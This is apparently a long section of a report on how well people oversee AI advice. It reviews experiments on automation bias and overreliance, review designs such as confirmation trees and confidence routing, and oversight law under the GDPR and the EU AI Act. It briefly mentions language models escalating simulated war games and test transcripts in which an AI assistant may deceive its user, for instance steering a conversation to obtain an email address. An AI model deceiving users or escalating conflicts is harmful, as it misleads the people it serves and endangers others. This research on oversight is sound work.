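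Shinkle also describes a manufacturer that used AI to turn bland stories about its supply chain into a vivid one about a year-long blockade. The new story shocked its executives into investing in local suppliers. The investment may have been wise, but the story contained no evidence that a blockade had become more likely. But a story by a good human writer might have had the same effect. To show that AI adds to the danger, an experimenter would have to present the same story under a human's name and under an AI's, as Goulas and colleagues did with exam marks.

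The evidence is weaker for the second step, that people will accept the machine's certainty. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's estimates too little weight. In a 2024 exercise about a crisis over Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders delayed their decisions rather than rushing to act, so that they could examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. Such delays carry their own risks in a war.

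It is also uncertain whether AI-written scenarios lean towards disaster. Language models have repeatedly escalated conflicts in simulated war games, and much writing about war describes how it spreads rather than how leaders avoided it. But the model in the workplace study produced no geopolitical scenarios. The task and the prompt probably matter a great deal, so a team that asks for the most surprising and damaging changes, as the OECD staff did, is likely to get them.

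The feedback loop requires someone who can react. An importer's preparations cannot change a storm's course, but if many importers read similar scenarios about one port and send their ships to another, they could cause a shortage of berths at the second port. A nuclear rival reacts faster and with much more at stake, so the loop is a serious possibility in that setting. However, the crises that illustrate it are invented, so they cannot show how often it would happen. Researchers could more easily test the earlier steps by asking officials to estimate the probability of an event before and after they read a scenario about it, with and without a percentage attached to the scenario.

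## Changes to the review procedure that have been tested

Most of the studies described so far measured how well people did with a fixed review procedure. Other researchers changed the procedure to see whether people would catch more errors. Some changes take almost no effort, such as adding a sentence of warning, while others need a second reviewer. A fair test of any change counts false alarms as well as errors caught.

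### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. They asked 199 people to lower the carbohydrates in pictured meals by swapping ingredients, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one design, people chose first and could revise their choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked to see it. Some of the other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and the rest had no AI.

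People followed wrong suggestions less often with the three slower designs than when the suggestion and explanation appeared at once, though they still followed some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. This matters to managers because staff tend to find ways around a step they dislike. The designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, so they may be least useful to the reviewers who most need to slow down.

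To decide first, the grain importer's analyst would write down her own estimate before opening the model's forecast. This would take a few minutes per question and leave a record of her first judgment. With a scenario set, she would first list the threats herself, much as the managers in the fault-tree research came up with further causes themselves.

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice might lower their accuracy. In *Beyond AI advice*, people whom the AI contradicted followed 20% of its wrong advice and 34% of its correct advice. If a stricter procedure halved both figures, people would gain about 1.3 percentage points of accuracy by keeping more of their correct answers, but lose about 3.6 points by keeping more of their mistakes. The loss would be larger because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. Deciding first improves accuracy if it makes people more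 selective about advice, but not if it only makes them more attached to their first answer.

### Explanations that help people check and explanations that persuade

An explanation can make a machine's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this in five studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to find the exit of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. In hard mazes, where checking the suggestion unaided took a lot of work, easy-to-follow explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong exit, but explanations that were hard to follow helped much less.

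Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance, unlike the bonuses offered to the emissions checkers and the radiologists. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. On this view, overreliance is partly a choice, and an organisation can reduce it by making checks easier.

A path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A language model's reasons for a 10% chance of a port closure can only partly be checked this way. If the model links to the union's notice, the analyst can confirm in a minute that the notice exists and what it announces, but she can't check as easily whether it justifies 10% rather than 30%.

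An explanation that people can't easily check may persuade them even when the advice is wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 diagnostic cases each. The students estimated the probabilities of the possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4, which was right 73.4% of the time, and then estimated again. A random half of the advice formats included an explanation. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

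The net benefit seems to be about 1.9 points, lower than the 3.2 the researchers report. The AI was right 73.4% of the time, so the 4.3-point gain on correct advice adds 0.734 × 4.3, or 3.2 points, to average accuracy. The 4.6-point loss on wrong advice subtracts 0.266 × 4.6, or 1.2 points. By the same arithmetic, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 52% of the time.

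An organisation that wants the best average decision may want explanations, even though they make its reviewers worse at catching errors. The students behaved as if explained advice were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. They could tell right advice from wrong a little, but they trusted both too much. Students who were unsure at the start reacted most strongly to explanations, gaining 13.8 points when the advice was correct and losing 14.4 when it was wrong.

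Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI is confident enough, and estimate that this would be worth 25% to 40% more than always showing them. The policy depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, which is not true of every model or task.

### Warnings about AI error

A warning is the easiest remedy to apply. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments about an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue and decided whether most of the cells were dark or light, which indicated whether the patient was ill. An AI labelled each of the first 60 samples. It was right about 50 of them and wrong about the ten that had one particular mix of colours, in which the majority was narrow but visible.

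The table shows how often people misjudged those ten samples. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two groups of nearly equal size.

| Experiment | What people were told | Share of the ten samples judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| First, 175 students | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| | 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
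| Second, 198 people online | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| | Nothing about mistakes | 30% |
| Third, 243 people online | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
| | Nothing about mistakes | 35% |
| | The same warning, but no AI to help | 4% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate. The first experiment only weakly supports that advice, because chance could easily explain the difference between 13% and 20%. The only clear difference was between people told that 20% of recommendations were wrong and people told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

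The third experiment used the same warning as the second, but the warning had almost no benefit while the AI was on. Even with the warning, people using the AI misjudged 32% of these samples, compared with 4% for people without the AI.

The warning did little obvious harm. In the first experiment, people who had read about the AI's errors were no less accurate than people who hadn't on the samples where its advice was good. An organisation therefore loses little by including a warning, as long as it doesn't rely on the warning as its safeguard.

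Reviewers can know roughly how often an AI is wrong without knowing which of its answers to doubt. In the first experiment, people who heard nothing about the AI's accuracy later guessed that it had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true 17% than the guesses of either informed group. Skitka's students with the flight monitor had likewise followed an aid that they believed made mistakes.

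People kept making some of the AI's errors after the researchers switched it off. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning then misjudged 24% of the same kind of sample on their own. Those who had read the warning misjudged 15%, and those who had never had the AI misjudged 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias, but this is tentative because the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically clear at that stage. If the carryover is real, an analyst who works from a biased model for a year may repeat its bias in forecasts she writes alone.

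### Accountability and two-person crews

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, held students accountable for different aspects of their performance on a simulated flight task. Students who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Students held accountable for other things, such as how fast they responded, did not show this improvement.

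Forecast reviewers often work under the less useful kind of accountability. A supervisor can see at once whether a reviewer finished on time but may wait months to learn whether her review improved the forecast. If he judges her by what he can see, he rewards speed. He could instead ask her to defend a few randomly chosen approvals while the evidence is still fresh, which would take the two of them perhaps an hour a week.

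Accountability is less certain to work on professionals. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes an earlier experiment with airline pilots in which imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

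One tested change is to add a second person, as cockpits have long done. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews missed events that the aid failed to announce, and followed its wrong instructions, as often as people working alone. Both crew members were watching the same aid, so when it missed an event, neither had a particular reason to look elsewhere. Each may also have assumed that the other was checking.

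The same experiment tested training about automation bias. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, which is slightly better than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent the bias. The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense. A person who has learned to distrust advice can question a wrong instruction, but to catch a problem the machine misses, she has to keep checking everything else on her own initiative.

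### Why people miss rare errors

As a model improves, its errors become rarer, and people are bad at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a rough imitation of luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

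People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they object. This is understandable, because if only one image in a hundred contains a tool, a faint grey shape probably isn't one. But the volunteers missed tools at four times the rate when tools were rare, although the tools were no harder to see.

Radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare among the cases they read. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half of the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

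Catch rates in experiments with planted errors are therefore probably higher than in everyday work. A reviewer who sees one altered digit a month would probably catch a smaller share than the 82% that people caught in the emissions tables.

### Planting errors in the queue

Airport screeners rarely see real threats, so airports add artificial ones. *Threat image projection* software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, a message explains that the threat was artificial, and another message appears if she misses it. She finds something more often than she would with real threats alone, and her employer can measure how many of the inserted items she catches.

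It is harder to find out whether the practice makes screeners better at spotting real weapons, because nobody knows how many real weapons get through. Later experiments by Wolfe's group also found that when targets become more common, people mainly become more willing to say "yes", so they catch more targets but also raise more false alarms.

As a rough example, a company that reviews 1,000 forecasts, ten of which contain an error, would have to add about 100 forecasts with planted errors to bring the share of wrong forecasts up to 10%. If its reviewers responded as Wolfe's volunteers did, their catch rate would rise from 70% to 84%, and they would find 1.4 more of the ten real errors. They would also have 10% more forecasts to read. If their false alarm rate rose by one percentage point, they would wrongly object to about ten more correct forecasts, which could easily cancel the benefit.

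Planting flawed forecasts is easier to defend as a way to measure reviewers than as a way to improve them. Reviewers would practise mainly on errors that are easy to plant, such as false dates, and might get no better at spotting a badly judged probability. Even if the company plants forecasts only to measure reviewers, it has to remove every one before anyone acts on it.

### Calling a second person only when the first disagrees with the machine

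The members of each crew in Skitka and Mosier's experiment shared an aid. A second person might help more if both people judged the case separately. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure of this kind for yes-or-no questions. A person and a machine each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

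The method saves work because most cases need only one person. Suppose that each person is right with probability p and the machine with probability m, and that their errors are independent. The tree reaches the right answer in three ways. The first person and the machine may both be right, or one of them may be right and the second person may side with that one. Adding up the three chances gives

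p·m + p·(1 − m)·p + (1 − p)·m·p

The expected number of human judgments is one plus the chance that the first person and the machine disagree:

1 + p·(1 − m) + (1 − p)·m

In this decision tree, a second reviewer decides the case when the first disagrees with the machine. Suppose reviewers are right 70% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The machine and the first reviewer are then both right in 56% of cases. The second reviewer correctly sides with the first in 9.8% of cases and with the machine in 16.8%. In total, the tree is right 82.6% of the time and needs an average of 1.38 human judgments per case. It is more accurate than the machine alone, even though each reviewer is less accurate than the machine.

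The reason is clearer if the tree is treated as a review in which the machine's answer is overridden only when two people, one after the other, disagree with it. Both will object to 49% of the machine's wrong answers (0.7 × 0.7) but to only 9% of its correct ones (0.3 × 0.3). A single reviewer who always trusted her own judgment would have a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%. Requiring a second objection lowers both rates, but it lowers the false alarm rate proportionally much more.

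Review that catches 49% of the machine's errors and wrongly flags 9% of its correct answers reduces errors only if the machine is wrong more than about 15.5% of the time. If the machine's accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, review by the same two people would make its answers slightly worse.

The calculation also assumes that the second person does not tend to make the same mistakes as the first. The third column of this table shows the results if, instead, the other people repeat the first person's answer, right or wrong, in 30% of cases and judge independently in the rest.

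| Procedure | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, people partly repeat each other | Human judgments per case, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 70% | 1 |
| Machine alone | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Majority of three people, with the third called only to break a tie | 78.4% | 74.1% | 2.42 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 78.8% | 1.38 |

A moderate amount of shared error is enough to make the tree less accurate than the machine. Something similar seems to happen with real judgments. Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing datasets, on skin cancer, faked videos, rearrest and world events. It beat the three-person vote in every dataset, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat votes among 15 people. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six datasets, and in five of them people agreed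 with one another more than they agreed with the machine, after allowing for chance agreement.

Two of the datasets contain forecasts. On 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a tournament that compared people with statistical models, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than the three-person vote. On 422 questions from ForecastBench, where the machine was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the tree was 4.5 points more accurate than the vote. The human forecasters were members of the public recruited online, so experts might have improved accuracy more.

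To apply the tree, Berger and colleagues converted the forecasts to yes or no, counting any human forecast above 50% as a yes. This discards much of the important information in a forecast. If the model's forecast for a port closure is 10% and the analyst's is 30%, both count as a no, and nobody calls a second person. The importer would have to define disagreement differently, for example as a gap of more than 15 percentage points, and the published results do not show how well that would work.

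The researchers also combined judgments that people had already made separately. In a working office, the second person would know that her colleague and the machine had disagreed, and might hear which answer her colleague had given. She could then defer to one of them, and the tree would lose the independence it depends on.

With the tree, the organisation can decide how readily the machine outputs "yes". If the machine outputs "yes" for everything, one person's "yes" is enough for a final "yes". If it outputs "no" for everything, both people have to say "yes". An importer that fears a missed closure more than a needless detour could choose a setting where the machine outputs "yes" for nearly everything.

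### Sending each case to a person or to the machine

With the tree, at least one person still has to judge every case. Another way to save effort is to let the machine handle some cases alone and ask people only about the rest, as the chest X-ray researchers recommended. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. People recruited online judged whether statements were true and were paid for accuracy. An AI based on GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true.

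The researchers first measured how often people were right after seeing each level of AI probability. They could then compare that with how often accepting the AI's answer would be right. If the AI's probabilities are calibrated and it gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, accepting "true" will be right 95% of the time. If people who see that 95% are right only 88% of the time, because some of them disagree with the AI, the AI should decide alone. At a probability of 60%, accepting the AI's answer is right 60% of the time, so if people are right 70% of the time, they should decide.

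In a second round, the researchers tried five policies on new judgments. They had predicted each policy's accuracy to within 1.6 percentage points. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people along with the AI's estimate. This was significantly more accurate than leaving every case to the AI. Hiding the estimate from people worked about as well, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people.

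The AI's advice matters more when a person has to decide every case. Under that rule, people who saw the AI's estimates did significantly better than people who didn't, and a signal with three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well as an exact probability. People made less effort when the AI was confident, but they did worse than the AI mainly because they overrated their own information.

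Routing has two drawbacks that don't show up in the accuracy figures. No one reviews the cases that the machine decides alone, so its most confident mistakes go uncorrected. The organisation also needs enough known outcomes to measure how accurate the machine and the staff are at each level of confidence. A fact-checking service can collect these in weeks, but an importer with a dozen port forecasts a year would need much longer.

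Routing also fails if the machine is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found this problem in GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They tested the model and more than 400 people on questions about science, logic, long texts and looked-up facts, and on transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The model was right on 68.9% of 952 test questions, while a majority of the people who answered were right on 49.9%. Routing by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

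The model was wrong and the human majority right in only 8.9% of cases, so even perfect routing between them would have reached only about 78% accuracy. On the transcripts, the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

People and the model did make different kinds of mistakes on some of those transcripts. People noticed when an assistant steered a conversation towards getting someone's email address, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest that assigning cases to people or the model based on the type of case might work better than relying on confidence. They noticed the pattern after the fact, in small groups of cases, so it needs a separate test.

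### Showing two answers, or breaking up the question

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions on which the model's confidence was lowest. They showed 46 new participants the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Seeing two answers might make people compare the evidence for each, whereas they are inclined to accept a single answer.

Accuracy on these hard questions rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% by majority vote, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Nearly all the clear improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the model had answered incorrectly, individual accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

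People adopted one of the suggestions 77% of the time when the model's answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. About a fifth of the suggestions they adopted when the model's answer was wrong were still correct, presumably because its second candidate was right, so people adopted a wrong suggestion in about 48% of all answers to those questions. Participants also tended to focus on the first candidate and neglect the second, which made offering two answers less effective than it might have been.

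In a third condition, the model split each question into an average of about nine smaller ones, and 59 people answered the ones it was unsure about. This helped with questions that needed several facts. It did not help with the deception transcripts, because the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, a model could split a port forecast into questions about strikes and storms but leave out the customs computers, and a person who answered only those questions would not notice the omission.

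### The average over many experiments

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence did not significantly change the shortfall.

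The average combines two opposite patterns. The combination tended to beat both people and the AI when people alone were more accurate, but it tended to be less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was the more accurate of the two. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating something. That difference may be mildly encouraging for teams that write scenarios with a language model, although none of the scenario studies described earlier compared the joint product with what the people or the model could produce alone.

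Nearly all of those experiments gave people advice and let them decide, and only three divided the work in advance. The newer studies have tested more of the alternatives, with modest results so far. The confirmation tree performed worse than the AI alone in all six datasets, and routing by confidence added at most 0.4 points in the tests with GPT-5-mini. The fact-checking experiment is the clearest success, since dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than using either alone.

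Even that success may not last. In a version of their paper dated August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o as the fact-checker. The best policy would still send some statements to people, but many fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the new model decide everything. They did not rerun the experiment with people, but assumed that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they had to the same probability from the old one.

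## Officials who must review risk scores, and the laws that require it

Public agencies rarely use the procedures described in the last section. Usually the software proposes a risk level or category, and an official may change it. European law relies heavily on that power, but few agencies publish how often officials use it. Some figures exist for Polish job centres and Catalan prisons.

### Polish job centres

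From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles according to their supposed employment potential. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. About a third were in the third profile, where they could get almost no help and had no right of appeal.

The software scored 24 answers. Eight, such as age and education, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. The counsellor could then accept the proposed profile or change it.

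Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, according to ministry figures from 2015 that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a similar early figure of just under one in 100, and the rate later stayed below 4%. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. This is compatible with the 0.58% rate because there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor in 2014, so that rate amounts to about 1.4 changed profiles per counsellor.

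Counsellors who objected had to type a justification for every change, and the software warned them that it recorded all changes. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, so even a short justification would have added noticeably to the work. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked time to consider the decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

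Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* that counsellors were reluctant to overrule the software even though they were critical of it. The researchers attribute this reluctance partly to policy and to how the offices worked. “Automation bias” describes such behaviour poorly, because a counsellor may know that a profile is wrong and still leave it unchanged. Warning counsellors about automation bias would not give them more time or protect them from their supervisors.

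Counsellors could also influence the result without openly changing it. The form listed 22 reasons for struggling to find work, but homelessness was not among them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a client whose main problem was having no address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The official override rate therefore understates how much counsellors shaped the results. Their influence probably did not always help clients, since the third profile gave them the least support.

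### Catalan prisons

Catalan prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Staff assess each prisoner about every six months, and the software turns each assessment into risk levels for outcomes such as violence in prison and reoffending after release. These levels inform decisions on temporary leave and parole.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reported that about 750 people worked with the tool every day. About 100 of them were *validators*, who decided whether the software's risk level was right. Jordi Camps, a senior official in the justice department, said that their decision matched the software's "in 95% of cases, if not more". That implies an override rate of 5% or less, but the figure is his estimate from an interview, not a published count.

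Validators may agree with the tool this often because it is accurate. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied it, says on ICREA's *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza* page that it is about as accurate as human experts. But he found that it tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If the officials would have been stricter on their own, they may often have deferred to the tool, unless the differences were usually too small to change the risk level.

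### Data that would show whether the reviews were ceremonial

An override rate alone cannot show whether reviewers tell right from wrong, but it does set a limit on how many errors they caught. They cannot have corrected more errors than they made changes, so

highest possible catch rate = override rate / share of scores that were wrong

The table applies this to the two reported rates, assuming that every change corrected an error.

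| Share of scores that were wrong | Highest possible catch rate in Poland (0.58% changed) | Highest possible catch rate in Catalonia (5% changed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58% | 100% |
| 5% | 11.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 50% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 25% |

In 2015, Poland's ministry changed its scoring formula to put 15%, 70% and 15% of the unemployed in the three profiles, instead of the original 20%, 60% and 20%. It expected this to alter the profiles of more than 10% of the unemployed. The new profiles were not clearly better, because the ministry had chosen these shares without estimating people's actual chances of finding work. If the new profiles were right and the old ones wrong, counsellors had openly corrected fewer than 6% of the errors, but nobody could count errors without a clearer standard for a correct profile. A counsellor could still ask whether a profile suited her client's needs.

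The Catalan tool predicts events that prisons can record. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the tool, checked what happened in the six months after each assessment. In the full version of the assessment, the software gave a high rating for violence in prison to 56% of prisoners who then became violent and to 21% of those who did not.

Suppose 5% of prisoners become violent, roughly the rate of incidents the audit describes. Among 1,000 assessments, 28 violent prisoners would have a high rating and 22 would not. Another 204 prisoners would have a high rating but not become violent. The software's rating would fail to match the outcome in 226 cases, while the validators changed at most 50 ratings. Most of the 204 high ratings may still have been reasonable, because the rate of violence would be about 12% among prisoners with high ratings and about 3% among the others,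 and a validator cannot know in advance which prisoners will become violent.

A fairer test would take the prisoners for whom the software proposed a high rating, and compare those whose ratings the validators lowered with those whose ratings they left high. If the validators had good reasons for lowering ratings, a smaller share of the first group should have become violent. If the shares were equal, the validators might as well have chosen at random. The comparison is imperfect because staff may watch a prisoner with a high rating more closely and so prevent the violence that would have justified it.

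To run this test, the prisons would have to keep the proposed rating, the final rating and the outcome together. Dribia Data Research recommends recording outcomes systematically and reporting on the tool's accuracy and bias at least every six months. The same reports could also cover the validators with little extra work.

Researchers can also test reviewers on old cases. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), participants used a machine-learning version of the Catalan tool to predict whether people released from prison would commit a new crime. An agency could use such a test to find out how often its own staff reject bad predictions and how often they reject good ones.

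Accidental faults in past scores could serve the same purpose, as they did with the child-welfare scores in Allegheny County. Written reasons for overrides are less useful because they cover only the cases that reviewers changed. Polish officials analysed the reasons for changed profiles in 2014, but counsellors had accepted more than 99% of profiles.

### When a credit score is already a decision

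Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. An organisation might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off whatever the software produces.

*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes official European guidelines under which organisations can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". According to the paper, nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

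The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a related problem in its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21) of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

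A German court asked whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The Court of Justice answered that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection, because if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the lender would not know enough to explain it.

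A forecast can therefore count as a decision even when someone other than the forecaster refuses the application. The score still falls under Article 22 if a loan officer's approval is a formality. SCHUFA can then lawfully produce the score only under one of the article's exceptions, and the person affected must have safeguards, such as being able to contest the result and have a person review it.

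The Court of Justice did not set a percentage at which a lender draws strongly on a score. A high refusal rate alone does not show that it does, since an officer might refuse 95% of people with poor scores after checking their finances herself and finding them bad. A regulator could instead compare applicants just above and just below the lender's cut-off. Their finances should be almost the same, so officers who judged for themselves would refuse both groups at similar rates. If they refused 15% of the applicants just above the line and 95% of those just below it, the score would in effect be determining the decision.

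This evidence would be better at showing whether Article 22 applies to the score than whether officers make good lending decisions. Officers who closely follow an accurate score may make better decisions than those who trust their own impressions, even though Article 22 would apply to the score. Ignoring a good score might involve real human judgment and still lead to worse decisions.

Alejandro Huergo, a law professor, told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 had "a big hole" for tools whose results officials may ignore, such as the one used in Catalan prisons. Judges there treat the prison administration as having made the decision, so a prisoner would find it very hard to appeal against the score. The SCHUFA judgment weakens the defence that officials are free to ignore the score. Prisoners may not benefit directly, however, because a separate EU directive governs data used in law enforcement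 and has its own rule on automated decisions.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further by regulating how people oversee *high-risk* systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits or risk of offending. The grain importer's port forecasts would not count as high-risk.

Article 14 covers the system's design and names automation bias. Article 26 adds duties for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The table lists the main duties alongside related measurements that neither article requires.

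| Who | What the Act requires | What neither article requires anyone to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, which develops the system | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and build in oversight measures or tell the deployer which to adopt | How many errors people catch when they use it |
| Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Whether those people make the results better or worse |
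| Person overseeing the system | Be in a position to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output or stop the system | How often she rejects wrong output and correct output |

The duties in the last row fall on the provider and the deployer rather than directly on the reviewer. The provider must supply a system that lets the reviewer do these things, and the deployer must choose someone able to do them. An official who knows about automation bias and has a working "reject" button could meet the description without ever catching an error. In experiments, warnings about AI mistakes helped unevenly at best, so awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

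The Act requires providers to state how accurate a high-risk system is, but not how accurate the system and its reviewer are together, although the two together may be less accurate than the system alone. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough to study violence in prison over the following few months, but a deployer that deleted its logs after six months could not use them to check predictions of reoffending over two years.

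Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate confirmation matters because two-person crews in the flight experiments did no better than individuals when both people watched the same aid.

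Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws give too little attention to the quality of oversight. Another gap is that the AI Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. The Act might therefore not have applied to the Polish profiling tool, whose designers set the points for each answer. Someone put in the wrong profile would have been harmed just as much if a machine-learning program had chosen the points.

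The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Agencies therefore have over a year to collect evidence on their reviewers before Article 14 applies to systems like the Catalan one, though the Act doesn't require them to do so.

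### Can a reviewer see bias in a single case?

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers connected with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight corrects discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair.

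The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, although the professionals' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants prioritized their company's interests over fairness. The researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

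Any reviewer would find it hard to do better case by case. Suppose a lender's software approves 60% of men and 52% of equally qualified women. An officer who opens one rejected woman's file will often see a borderline applicant whose rejection looks defensible. The officer can't tell whether the software would have approved a man with the same finances. An analyst who compares 500 men with 500 women would see the eight-point gap, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred such comparisons.

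Discrimination of this kind is a pattern across many recommendations. An organisation can find it by testing the system before use and checking its results regularly, and can correct it for everyone at once. Individual reviewers are better placed to notice that a particular applicant's income is out of date.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green made the best-known argument against such laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials may overrule the software, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them depend on people to recognise and correct a machine's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably.

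He also argues that if people can't provide the promised protection, requiring them to review the output gives false reassurance and makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the official who approved the result. The rule may therefore do harm even if review doesn't change accuracy, because the agency might never have adopted the system without the promise of review.

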